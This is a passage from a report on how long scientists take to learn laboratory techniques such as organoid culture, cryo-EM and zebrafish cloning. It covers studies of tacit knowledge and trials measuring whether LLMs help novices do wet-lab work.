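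The mix of cell types didn't differ significantly between sites at day 14 or day 84, and all three sites grew organoids with a similar layered structure. However, the organoids differed between sites in size at day 14 and in general appearance at day 35. The number of genes whose activity differed between sites rose from 786 at day 14 to 2,188 at day 84. After day 56, some organoids burst, most often in Philadelphia, where the bursting began within a few days of a bioreactor motor failing.

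For most of the cell-type comparison, the team analysed one organoid per batch and chose organoids that looked good. The agreement between sites therefore shows that every site could produce some good organoids, but typical ones may have differed more. With about four batches per site, the study could also have missed moderate differences.

The study is encouraging about the protocol, but it doesn't show how long a laboratory starting alone would take to learn it, because the results cover only the batches after the practice runs. The three groups had also prevented several problems in advance. A newcomer would have to choose the cells and gel without their help, and would have no organoids from another site for comparison. Even if nothing went wrong, a month of practice like theirs and a full 84-day batch would take nearly four months.

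A batch could also go wrong before the organoids form. Small differences in the iPS cells' gene activity before day 0 were associated with the mix of cells at day 14, although every culture had passed the usual tests for undifferentiated cells. A beginner could therefore carry out every later step correctly and still get a poor batch.

### How many corrections fit into a year?

Suppose a trainee has to grow brain organoids for three months before judging them, and starts each batch only after judging the last. That allows four rounds of correction a year. A trainee who can judge intestinal organoids after a week could get about 50 rounds in the same time.

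The trainee could instead start a new batch every month and get ten results in the first year, one each month from the third to the twelfth. But the first three batches would start before the trainee had any results to learn from, and each correction would still take three months to show its effect. If each correction has to build on the result of the last, the trainee can still complete only four rounds in the year.

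An early check shortens the wait. Suppose half the batches have visibly failed by two weeks, and the trainee replaces them at once. If the other half take 13 weeks, the average is seven and a half weeks, and the trainee gets through about seven batches a year.

| Schedule in the first year | Two-week results | Three-month results |
|---|---|---|
| One batch at a time | None | 4 |
| One batch at a time, with an early check | About 7 | 3 or 4 |
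| A new batch every month | None | 10 |
| A new batch every month, with an early check | 12 | About 5 |

The last schedule produces fewer three-month results than the one above it because the trainee no longer spends months feeding batches that have already failed. The trainee could use the time saved to start more batches.

These gains depend on whether the trainee can tell a bad batch from a good one at two weeks, which is itself a skill. *Interpretable Multi-Feature Optical Analysis for Stage- and Batch-Aware Quality Assessment* explains that experienced reviewers look for features such as a compact shape and a clear boundary, but their judgements can differ, and an organoid's normal appearance changes as it grows. *Protocol for quality control screening of brain organoid morphology* proposes selecting organoids by measurements of size, shape and surface instead of by experience. Software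 can also help. *Organoid Intelligent Morphomics*, a review, cites a program that used day-9 images of pituitary organoids to predict their state at day 40 with 79% accuracy.

An early check also misses faults that develop later. The organoids in Philadelphia began to burst only after day 56, so a trainee with that problem would have waited at least eight weeks to discover it and at least another eight to find out whether a change had helped.

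## What makes the learning period long or short?

Learning takes longest when results come back slowly, when each correction has to wait for the one before it, or when nobody notices an error. Practising the hand movements often takes up the smaller part of the time. In one well-documented case, eight laboratories had a training course, shared materials and expert help, and still took about a year on average to qualify. They seem to have spent much of that time on preparation and checks.

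### A simple model

For a rough estimate, we can add up three kinds of time:

$$L \approx S + (R \times F) + E$$

Here $L$ is the learning period and $S$ is the setup time, which covers equipment, materials and permits. $R$ is the number of successive rounds of correction the learner needs, $F$ is the feedback time for each round, and $E$ is the time lost to undetected errors. The model is an aid to reasoning, and nobody has measured its terms for any of the four techniques. The terms can also overlap, for example when someone trains elsewhere while their own laboratory waits for a microscope.

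The length of the learning period depends partly on how quickly results come back. A learner who needs ten rounds of trial and error will finish in about two working weeks if each result takes a day, but in 40 weeks if each result takes four weeks, even with the same ability and the same mistakes.

A round is an attempt whose result changes what the learner does next, so a learner can complete far fewer rounds than attempts. Someone who fails to seal a pipette ten times in a day and has no idea why has completed at most one round.

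Undetected errors are a separate factor because more feedback of the same kind doesn't remove them. The Vermont group that solved the structure of the wrong protein had been getting results that looked good throughout.

Running attempts in parallel can save a lot of time, but only if the attempts test different causes. Suppose a culture has failed, there are six plausible causes, and each test takes four weeks. Testing the causes one after another takes 14 weeks on average and 24 at worst. Starting six cultures together, each with a different cause corrected, should identify the cause in four weeks. Six identical cultures also take four weeks, but if they all fail, the learner knows only that the first failure wasn't bad luck, and all six causes remain plausible.

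Even the better design doesn't work if there are two faults and either one alone can ruin the culture. All six cultures then fail, because each still has at least one fault, and there are 15 possible pairs to test. It is much easier to start from a system that already works and replace one part at a time with the laboratory's own version, because a failure then points to the latest change. Stanford's cryo-EM trainees do something like this when they practise on a standard protein before trying their own.

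### The four techniques compared

| Skill | Endpoint | Documented period | Feedback time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch clamping in living mice | "Reasonably good", perhaps 3 recordings in 10 attempts | About 4 months | Minutes to see a failure, sometimes days to explain it | Weak: one engineer's account |
| Cryo-EM: running a smaller microscope | Independent operation | From 40 hours of practice to about a month | Hours to days | Moderate: one entry requirement, one group's estimate |
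| Cryo-EM: a new laboratory | First structure of its own protein | Roughly 2 to 4 years | A day with a microscope nearby, weeks or months without | Good dates, but only one laboratory |
| Reprogramming: looking after iPS cells | Responding to changes in the cells | Several weeks, for people who already grew other cells | Days | Weak: fieldwork in one laboratory |
| Reprogramming: making a new line | None documented | Unknown | About 25 days for colonies, weeks more to see which survive | None on learning |
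| Organoids from adult tissue | Basic handling | One or two sessions of a few hours, for people who already grow cells | One to two weeks | Weak: course outlines |
| Brain organoids | None documented | Unknown | Two weeks for an early check, about 12 for a full one | None on learning |

The periods don't rank the techniques by difficulty, because the endpoints are so different.

The two skills with no documented learning period also have some of the slowest feedback, and these facts are probably related. Following one person through ten successive batches of brain organoids, each grown for 12 weeks, would take more than two years. Few people would run that study, and many trainees would leave before it ended.

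### Learning from people who have done it

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when others had managed only about half that. By the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) describes the laser as a convenient subject because it either worked or didn't, which made success easy to recognise. Anyone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days.

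Collins interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the North American ones that had supplied the know-how. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Two attempts to learn from a person who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser also failed. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or exchanged staff with one.

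Contact often wasn't enough. Many laboratories failed after their first visit and had to go back or call again. One British group, which took up the laser too late to be in the study, built what looked like an exact copy of a working device, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

One difficulty was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. In the *Physics Today* interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. Circuit diagrams usually don't show how long the wires should be, so someone working from one would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

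Experts can also pass on mistakes. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. In the model, those months count as time lost to an undetected error, because the group was trying to meet a requirement that didn't exist.

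The study is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it first appears, because scientists withheld some of the missing information. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A much more detailed article came out later, with scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors, so their attempt didn't test whether the article was enough by itself. Collins accepts that someone might build the laser from published sources, and his cases show only that the early papers weren't enough.

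### Three weeks side by side

Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), follows a single transfer more closely. It describes how physicists in Glasgow achieved a high quality factor, or Q, in sapphire crystals. Q measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away, and physicists wanted high-Q crystals as mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. A group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but no Western laboratory had got above about 50 million until the Glasgow group did in the summer of 1999.

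To measure Q, the physicists hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and time the decay. Energy lost through the thread, its clamp and any remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is. Some of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high Q.

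Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it and never measured more than about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that the piece wasn't as good as he had said. He returned in June 1999 with another piece, and after a further week, including 90 hours in the laboratory, the group measured more than 100 million. This was about a year after the first visit, but the two teams had worked side by side for only three weeks of that time.

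Some of what the group learned shortened the feedback time. The group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov halved the pumping time by accepting a poorer vacuum for trial runs and saving the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal, so the group wasted fewer set-ups.

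Checkhov also changed the group's idea of when to trust a measurement. The Glasgow physicists had been inclined to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, but Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result. Repeated runs agree just as well when they all have the same leak, so consistency had been misleading the group, much as it misled the StemBANCC laboratory whose repeats matched so closely.

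Other details would be hard to put in a protocol. The thread needed grease where it touched the crystal, and too much or too little lowered the Q. The Russians had published advice to use a fatty film, such as pork fat, but could not specify the amount. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When the Glasgow group tried this, they found that only some people had suitable skin, and they began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

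Collins sorts this know-how by why it is missing from the instructions. Experts may conceal it, or not realise that a newcomer needs to be told. They may be able to show it but not describe it, as with the grease. Or they may do something important without noticing. Better written instructions could fix the first two problems straight away, and the last once someone works out what matters. A video might help with some of what experts can only show.

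### Does contact do the work?

Contact with experts also brings materials, trust and motivation, so a laboratory's success after a visit doesn't prove that tacit knowledge was the reason. All three were present in Glasgow. Checkhov supplied fine Chinese silk thread to replace the group's steel piano wire, and the study can't separate the benefit of the thread from the benefit of knowing how to use it. The Russian crystal is a less likely explanation, because an American-grown one soon gave a similar result.

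The Glasgow physicists kept going through months of failure, without having seen a high value measured, because they had watched Checkhov work and trusted him. Collins argues that such trust is one of the main benefits of a visit, since someone who doubts the original result, or expects it to be easy to reproduce, will give up too early.

The sapphire case also shows that contact isn't strictly necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently reproduced the Russian values using tungsten wire.

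In a larger-scale study, *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1998) found that American biotechnology firms tended to start up when and where leading discoverers of gene sequences were actively publishing. They argued that the know-how was hard to get without working alongside such people. That fits Collins's findings, but their data cover when and where firms began, not how long anyone took to learn. Firms may also have started near discoverers because the discoverers attracted investors and staff.

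Gene cloning is a partial counterexample. In the late 1970s, only a few laboratories could clone a gene, which means inserting it into bacteria that then make copies of it. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York ran a three-week course on the technique in 1980, and 172 people applied for 16 places. The course protocols became the basis of a manual, *Molecular Cloning*, which has sold more than 200,000 copies over several editions. The historian Creager writes in *Recipes for recombining DNA* that the manual's recipes and clear instructions opened gene cloning to non-specialists.

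Other conditions contributed to the manual's success. Companies were already selling the enzymes, researchers shared collections of cloned DNA, and in 1978 US authorities had begun to relax safety rules that had kept much of the work in special facilities. Nobody knows how many buyers learned from the book alone. The manual may have done better than the early laser papers because it grew out of protocols for teaching newcomers, whereas Collins thinks the first laser papers were written almost entirely to claim priority.

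Even routine methods depend partly on craft. Jordan and Lynch (1992), in *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique*, studied the "plasmid prep", a standard way of extracting small rings of DNA from bacteria. Collins cites their work for its account of how craft practices in biological preparations continue to vary. Lynch (2002), in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, adds that laboratories and even individual technicians have their own handwritten versions of protocols, and that molecular biologists know the written steps don't exactly match what people do. This variation needn't slow a learner, because several versions may work equally well, but it becomes a problem when something fails and the learner can't tell which differences matter.

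Collins's studies show which details laboratories were missing, how they eventually got them and roughly how much time some of them lost. The studies can't show how contact affects the length of the learning period. That would require giving some laboratories only the instructions, others the instructions and materials, and a third group both plus a visit, then comparing how long they took. Researchers have begun to test a separate question by experiment, which is whether beginners can manage without a teacher at all.

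Collins also suggests an easy way to get better data. Papers could state how many months and runs a result took the first time, and how many runs it takes now. Newcomers would then know how long to persist, and anyone studying learning periods would have the figures that are now missing for all four techniques.

### A planned transfer

The laser and sapphire laboratories had to arrange their own help. By contrast, a consortium of HIV vaccine researchers planned the transfer of one technique to eight laboratories, two each in Thailand and India and one each in China, Germany, South Africa and Uganda. The technique measures how well antibodies in blood serum stop HIV from infecting cells. Infected cells produce light, so effective antibodies make the sample dimmer.

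*International Technology Transfer of a GCLP-Compliant HIV-1 Neutralizing Antibody Assay* (Ozaki, Gao and colleagues, 2012) describes a programme that trained laboratories to run this assay. Each laboratory sent at least one person for training, which typically took four weeks and in most cases was at Duke University in North Carolina. Trainees read the procedures, watched the assay, did it under supervision and then did it alone. To pass the final competency test, they had to get at least 80% of their results, each for one combination of serum and virus, within threefold of the reference values.

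The trainees then went home to teach their colleagues and set up the test. To qualify, a laboratory had to show that its equipment and cells were sound, repeat the validation experiments, pass another competency test and satisfy an outside auditor. All eight qualified, taking 12.8 months on average (standard deviation 9.4), and the fastest took six months.

Ozaki and colleagues don't give each laboratory's time, but at least one of the eight must have taken about two years or more. The average was 12.8 months and none took less than six, so the spread could not otherwise be as wide as it was.

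The laboratories seem to have spent little of this time learning to do the test. Results come about two days after the cells and virus are mixed, and laboratories needed only 1.4 attempts on average to pass the stage that measures the strength of a virus stock. When tested for competency on their own premises, the seven laboratories with comparable results got 95% of the values within the permitted range.

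The quality checks alone probably set a minimum of nearly six months, because each laboratory had to test its cell stocks for a common bacterial contaminant at intervals up to week 24 of culture. So even a laboratory that got everything right the first time could hardly have finished much sooner than the fastest one did.

Setup explains much of the rest. Visas for the training in the United States took eight months on average, but it is unclear how much of that wait the 12.8 months include. Some laboratories then had to wait for government approval to spend their funding or for permission to import equipment and materials. Others had little experience of antibody tests under the strict quality rules for clinical trials and had trouble designing experiments and interpreting the data. Ozaki and colleagues don't say which laboratories had which problems, so we can't tell how many months each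 problem added.

One mistake shows that good training can still leave gaps that clearer written instructions help to fill. The test uses a chemical that helps the virus infect cells but can poison them at high doses. Staff had been taught to choose a concentration slightly below the one that gave the brightest signal, but several laboratories chose the one with the brightest signal. The organisers blamed their written procedure, so they revised it and provided several worked examples and more support.

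The programme suggests that capable laboratories can all succeed when someone plans the transfer, and that the remaining delays are mostly ones that practice can't shorten. But the organisers had chosen laboratories with experience of HIV research. The programme also supplied plenty of contact as well as materials, so it doesn't show that contact is unnecessary.

### Finding the hard steps

Learning also goes faster when a laboratory knows which steps are difficult, because only the people who do those steps need the long training. In *Advancing nuclear transfer cloning in zebrafish (Danio rerio) into a translational pathway*, Bodenstein, Poulos and colleagues (2024) broke zebrafish cloning into 30 steps and asked the laboratory that had refined the technique how much training each step needed. The operator destroys the DNA in an egg with a laser and replaces it with the nucleus of a body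 cell.

The laboratory estimated that 22 of the steps need about eight weeks of training and considered them suitable for part-time staff such as students. It estimated 16 to 24 weeks for seven others, including all the work on the egg under the microscope. These are one expert laboratory's estimates, not measurements of trainees.

Most of the difficulty lies in turning the egg. Sperm normally enter the egg through a funnel about 0.008 mm across, which the operator has to find and line up twice, once for the laser and once for the needle. People with one or two months' experience take five to ten minutes for each alignment. Those with more than six months' experience take two minutes for the first and one for the second.

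For a normal session of 30 eggs, the alignments alone would therefore take a beginner five to ten hours and an experienced operator an hour and a half. The eggs start to deteriorate after about two hours on the dish, so a beginner who tried all 30 would ruin most of them by being slow, even if every movement was correct. It makes sense for beginners to practise on fewer eggs at a time.

The final result is also a poor guide to whether a learner is improving. In published protocols, about 2% of attempts produce a cloned fish. If that rate applies to each egg, even an expert who completes 30 eggs per session will get no fish in more than half of sessions. A learner needs an earlier signal, such as how long it takes to align an egg.

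Bodenstein and colleagues also found steps where errors can go unnoticed. Less experienced staff can't always tell when eggs are of poor quality, and may spend hours on eggs that were never going to develop. As a useful safeguard, the laboratory fertilises some eggs from the same batch in the ordinary way, and discards the whole batch if fewer than 70% of those are fertilised when staff check the next day. But nobody checks the sperm first, so bad sperm can make good eggs look bad. Bodenstein and colleagues recommend checking both eggs and sperm at the start, and advise laboratories new to the technique to consider hiring someone experienced.

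### Tools that replace skill

Once a laboratory has identified a hard step, it can sometimes practise that step separately. *The Microfluidic Trainer* (Costa, Falzetti and colleagues, 2020) describes a cheap plastic plate for practising how to fill channels less than half a millimetre wide with a pipette. The plate shows at once whether the user has added too much liquid. Eight volunteers practised on it for three half-hour sessions over a day and a half, and afterwards filled a real device more successfully than before. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from using the real device a second time.

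Costa and colleagues also tested 21 people who had never used such a device. How much they had used a pipette in the past six months predicted how well they did on the practice plate, but their total pipetting experience didn't. That fits with the US cryo-EM centers' decision to let some badges expire after a few months.

A better tool can make some practice unnecessary. In zebrafish cloning, removing the membrane around each embryo with two needles takes a novice about two minutes and an expert about 15 seconds. Bodenstein and colleagues found that a brief soak in an enzyme loosens the membranes of a whole batch at once. Learners then no longer need the needle skill, but they do have to master the timing of the soak, because soaking the embryos too long damages them.

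*Rapid and easy-to-use ES cell manipulation device with a small groove* (Funano, Tone and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar approach to picking stem-cell colonies, one of the steps in making a new iPS line. Normally the operator searches a dish under the microscope, sucks up one colony with a pipette and carries it to a separate plate. The new device is made of moulded silicone, with a groove down the middle and small wells beside it. The colonies line up at the bottom of the groove, where they are easy to find, and the operator moves them only a short distance.

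In a test by Funano and colleagues, a beginner with less than a year's experience transferred mouse embryonic stem cell colonies 2.3 times as fast with the device as without it, and an expert with more than five years' experience was 1.5 times as fast. The beginner with the device was about as fast as the expert. Only these two operators were tested, and each made four transfers by each method, so the ratios could easily differ for other people. The researchers timed the transfers but did not compare how many colonies survived. The operator also still has to choose the colony, which in reprogramming is the part that takes a trained eye.

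## Can beginners learn laboratory skills from the internet or AI alone?

Beginners can learn some basic laboratory skills without a teacher. In the largest trial so far, more than half of the participants with only the internet learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, but fewer than one in ten completed a longer sequence of tasks. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no clear difference to how many completed the sequence. Some participants with AI failed because the models gave them wrong advice, and newer models no longer make several of those mistakes.

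### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now beat experts on many written biology tests. Active Site wanted to know whether LLMs also help novices do laboratory work, partly because such help could reach people who want to make dangerous viruses.

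For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. After everyone took a four-hour lesson in using LLMs, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory, with 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total).

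Staff taught the participants only safety. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, so people had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. They couldn't ask anyone for help, because Active Site blocked email and messaging and let them read online forums but not post. They also weren't allowed to study at home.

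The five tasks were measuring small volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, cloning DNA, making a viral vector (here, a harmless virus that carries a gene into cells) and measuring the amount of a particular RNA. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing the cells, cloning the DNA and making the vector.

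The table's success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and LLMs (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Viral vector | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

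On the main measure, five people succeeded with the internet alone and four with LLMs. Two more successes in the LLM group would have reversed the order.

The difference was clearest in cell culture, at 68.8% with LLMs against 55.3% without (P = 0.059). If LLMs made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The test checked only for a benefit, and one that also allowed for harm would have given a P value of roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 80% against 63%, which met the cut-off (P = 0.025). But excluding people who dropped out weakens the comparison, because random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups are alike.

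The LLM group also learned to grow cells about six days sooner on average, counting anyone who hadn't succeeded by the end as having taken the whole period. The median time to success was 31 days with LLMs and 45 without, and the median number of attempts was three rather than four. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so these times partly reflect how well they organised their work.

Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps and found the LLM group ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones. A few extra people making a good start can therefore put a group ahead at every step that follows.

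### What an interval that includes 1 means

Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

If 20% of beginners can do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% could do it with LLMs, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. Since that range includes 20%, the trial doesn't establish whether LLMs helped. Under the model, the probability that they helped is about 86%, which is enough to support a guess but is weak evidence. The trial gives firmer grounds for doubting a very large effect, because a tripling of the success rate, to 60%, falls outside the range.

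The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect at success rates this low. Hong and colleagues calculate that if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting it.

For the core sequence, the combined model estimates a ratio of 1.32 in favour of LLMs, even though the LLM group did slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.79. This happens because the model's estimate for each task also depends on the results of the others. That is sensible if LLMs help about equally with every task, but they seem to have helped with cell culture and not with cloning.

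### The internet-only group as a human baseline

The internet-only group provides a measured learning period for dozens of beginners with the same starting point and the same test. Such a measurement is missing for all four frontier techniques. To pass the cell culture task, a participant had to keep human cells growing through three passages in a row, with at least 85% of the cells alive after each of the last two. In this group, 42 of 76 people passed. They had shown more than a first success but not reliable performance, since they could fail any number of times before passing once.

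The median of 45 days corresponds to about 32 sessions, or 130 hours in the laboratory, though people spent some of that time on other tasks. The median falls close to the end of the trial, so people were probably still learning when it ended, and a longer trial might well have produced a higher success rate.

Hong and colleagues write that success with cells was much higher than they had anticipated. They had expected less because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge a cell's health from a mentor. Their surprise is hard to understand, because when they calculated how many people to recruit, they assumed that 53% of the internet-only group would succeed with cells, which is almost exactly what happened. Their assumptions for the other core tasks were much less accurate. They assumed 58.5% would succeed at cloning and 42% at the vector, but only 18% and 12% did. The vector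 figure is low even though Active Site relaxed the pass mark to match what its own staff could achieve. It did this after the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

The people who finished the whole sequence seem to have been good at laboratory work in general. Participants could try the vector only after succeeding with cells, so finishing meant passing both the cloning and the vector. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about 2% of the internet-only group, or two people at most, would have passed both, but five did. The LLM group shows the same pattern, with about two expected and four observed. The numbers are small, but they fit the wide differences between learners in the surgical and veterinary studies.

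Previous biology experience didn't predict who would succeed with cells, although nobody in the trial had much of it. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reasoning with shapes and patterns had nearly double the odds of success. The average score was about 115, one standard deviation above the population average of 100. The baseline describes bright students who had free time and were paid for their time. It may be a good guide to how a research laboratory's recruits would do, but it would be optimistic for the general public.

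It is also a baseline for a person rather than a laboratory. Active Site supplied the equipment, cells and materials, so participants avoided the setup time that delayed the HIV laboratories. It also simplified some tasks, especially cloning, and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to make the whole sequence work. Someone whose cloning had failed could still try to make the vector with DNA that Active Site provided.

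None of the tasks was a frontier technique. The cells came from a line used worldwide that tolerates mistakes much better than iPS cells do. The most successful novices in the trial reached about the level at which the technicians in Suzuki's eye-research laboratory began their weeks of iPS training.

### Why YouTube came out on top

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The LLM group did so even though its members sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used LLMs more than any single website.

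Hong and colleagues think a demonstration may convey sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. This is plausible, and it fits Collins's category of know-how that experts can show but can't describe. The internet-only group had teachers of a kind, because its members could watch experienced people do the work, but they had no one to watch them and point out mistakes.

An LLM could have done a little of that, since participants could upload photographs and ask what was wrong. But 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, and participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed with cells. Heavier LLM use overall did not clearly predict success either.

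The preference for YouTube is only an opinion. The survey compared YouTube with each LLM separately, so people who valued AI may have split their votes among three companies' models. People who searched YouTube more often did somewhat better at working with cells, but the link could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

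### When the AI was wrong

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that the novices' lack of manual skill to apply the models' knowledge of biology only partly explains the result. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy institute RAND, went back through the LLM group's conversations and laboratory notebooks.

They focused on cloning, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right way to join them. Both choices can be made on a computer, so LLMs should have been good at helping with them. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 then produced the correct DNA, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle.

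The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That leaves 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Counting from the original 56 would have given a success rate of 21%.

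Under the earlier model of learning periods, these people lost time to undetected errors. Practising the hand movements couldn't have prevented these errors, because the plan was already wrong before they started the experiment. A novice would have trouble noticing such a mistake, and may not know enough to doubt a confidently stated answer or ask a better question.

We can roughly estimate how much correct advice would have helped. If all 60 had used a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the group, would have completed the cloning instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well were likely better at lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway.

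Better cloning advice would have raised the overall completion rate by less. Fourteen people in the LLM group made the vector, and four of them also succeeded at cloning. If perfect advice had got the other ten through cloning, only 18% of the group would have finished the core sequence, unless more people had also made the vector.

### What experts had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results.

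| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected too much of the novices and far too much of the AI. They had some reason to, because OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, which evaluates AI systems.

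The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, expecting more than four times as many internet-only novices to finish as actually did. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the other forecasters could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it suggests that people who know a technique well can forget how hard it was to learn, which matters for every learning period based on a practitioner's estimate. These virologists underestimated the difficulty, whereas experts in sperm injection appear to have exaggerated it.

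They may also have misjudged the trial's conditions rather than the learners' ability. A virologist who expects a student to succeed in eight weeks is probably imagining one with a protocol and a colleague at the next bench, neither of which the trial allowed.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had already tried to measure the same kind of benefit in ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a wet laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an earlier OpenAI model. They had about three days to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it, and those who failed could try once more.

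On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, and one of the five without. Nearly all the failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria and start them making the protein. A gap this large in AI's favour would appear about one time in four even if AI made no difference, so the result is very weak evidence of how large any benefit is.

The second attempts add even less evidence. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four people with AI and three without had succeeded by the end, but they describe only one extra success in the group without AI, which would bring that group's total to two, not three. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so neither group was learning from the internet or AI alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard the study as a pilot and say it isn't a true measure of what people can do unaided.

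Their observations are more useful than their counts. People complained that the model's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work. This may also partly explain YouTube's popularity in the later trial, since a learner holding a pipette can watch a video more easily than read several pages.

### Has the benefit grown since 2025?

AI's advice has improved, but it is less clear how much more beginners now achieve at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions much better. That should especially help novices, who often don't know what to ask. A new trial would be needed to measure how many more people succeed when they follow the advice.

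The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is more positive in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests on leading models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the report's conclusion that novices with an LLM to help them "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". The article also says the models were better than PhD-level experts at helping people work out why an experiment had failed. If that holds for real learners, it could matter a great deal for a technique like patch clamping, where beginners often can't explain their failures.

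The quoted sentence doesn't give the number of novices who succeeded, or how many would have done so without AI. Transformer also reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, but that figure doesn't measure whether they could carry it out. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AI is helping non-experts do laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. AI's contribution is hard to judge without comparison figures, because more than half of Active Site's internet-only group learned cell culture without any AI.

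*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, is more cautious and calls the evidence from laboratory tasks mixed. According to the review, AI gives non-experts easier access to biological information, but their lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill is still a significant barrier. The benefit may also depend on what people already know, and experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps. Active Site tested only novices, so its results may not apply to trained biologists learning a new technique.

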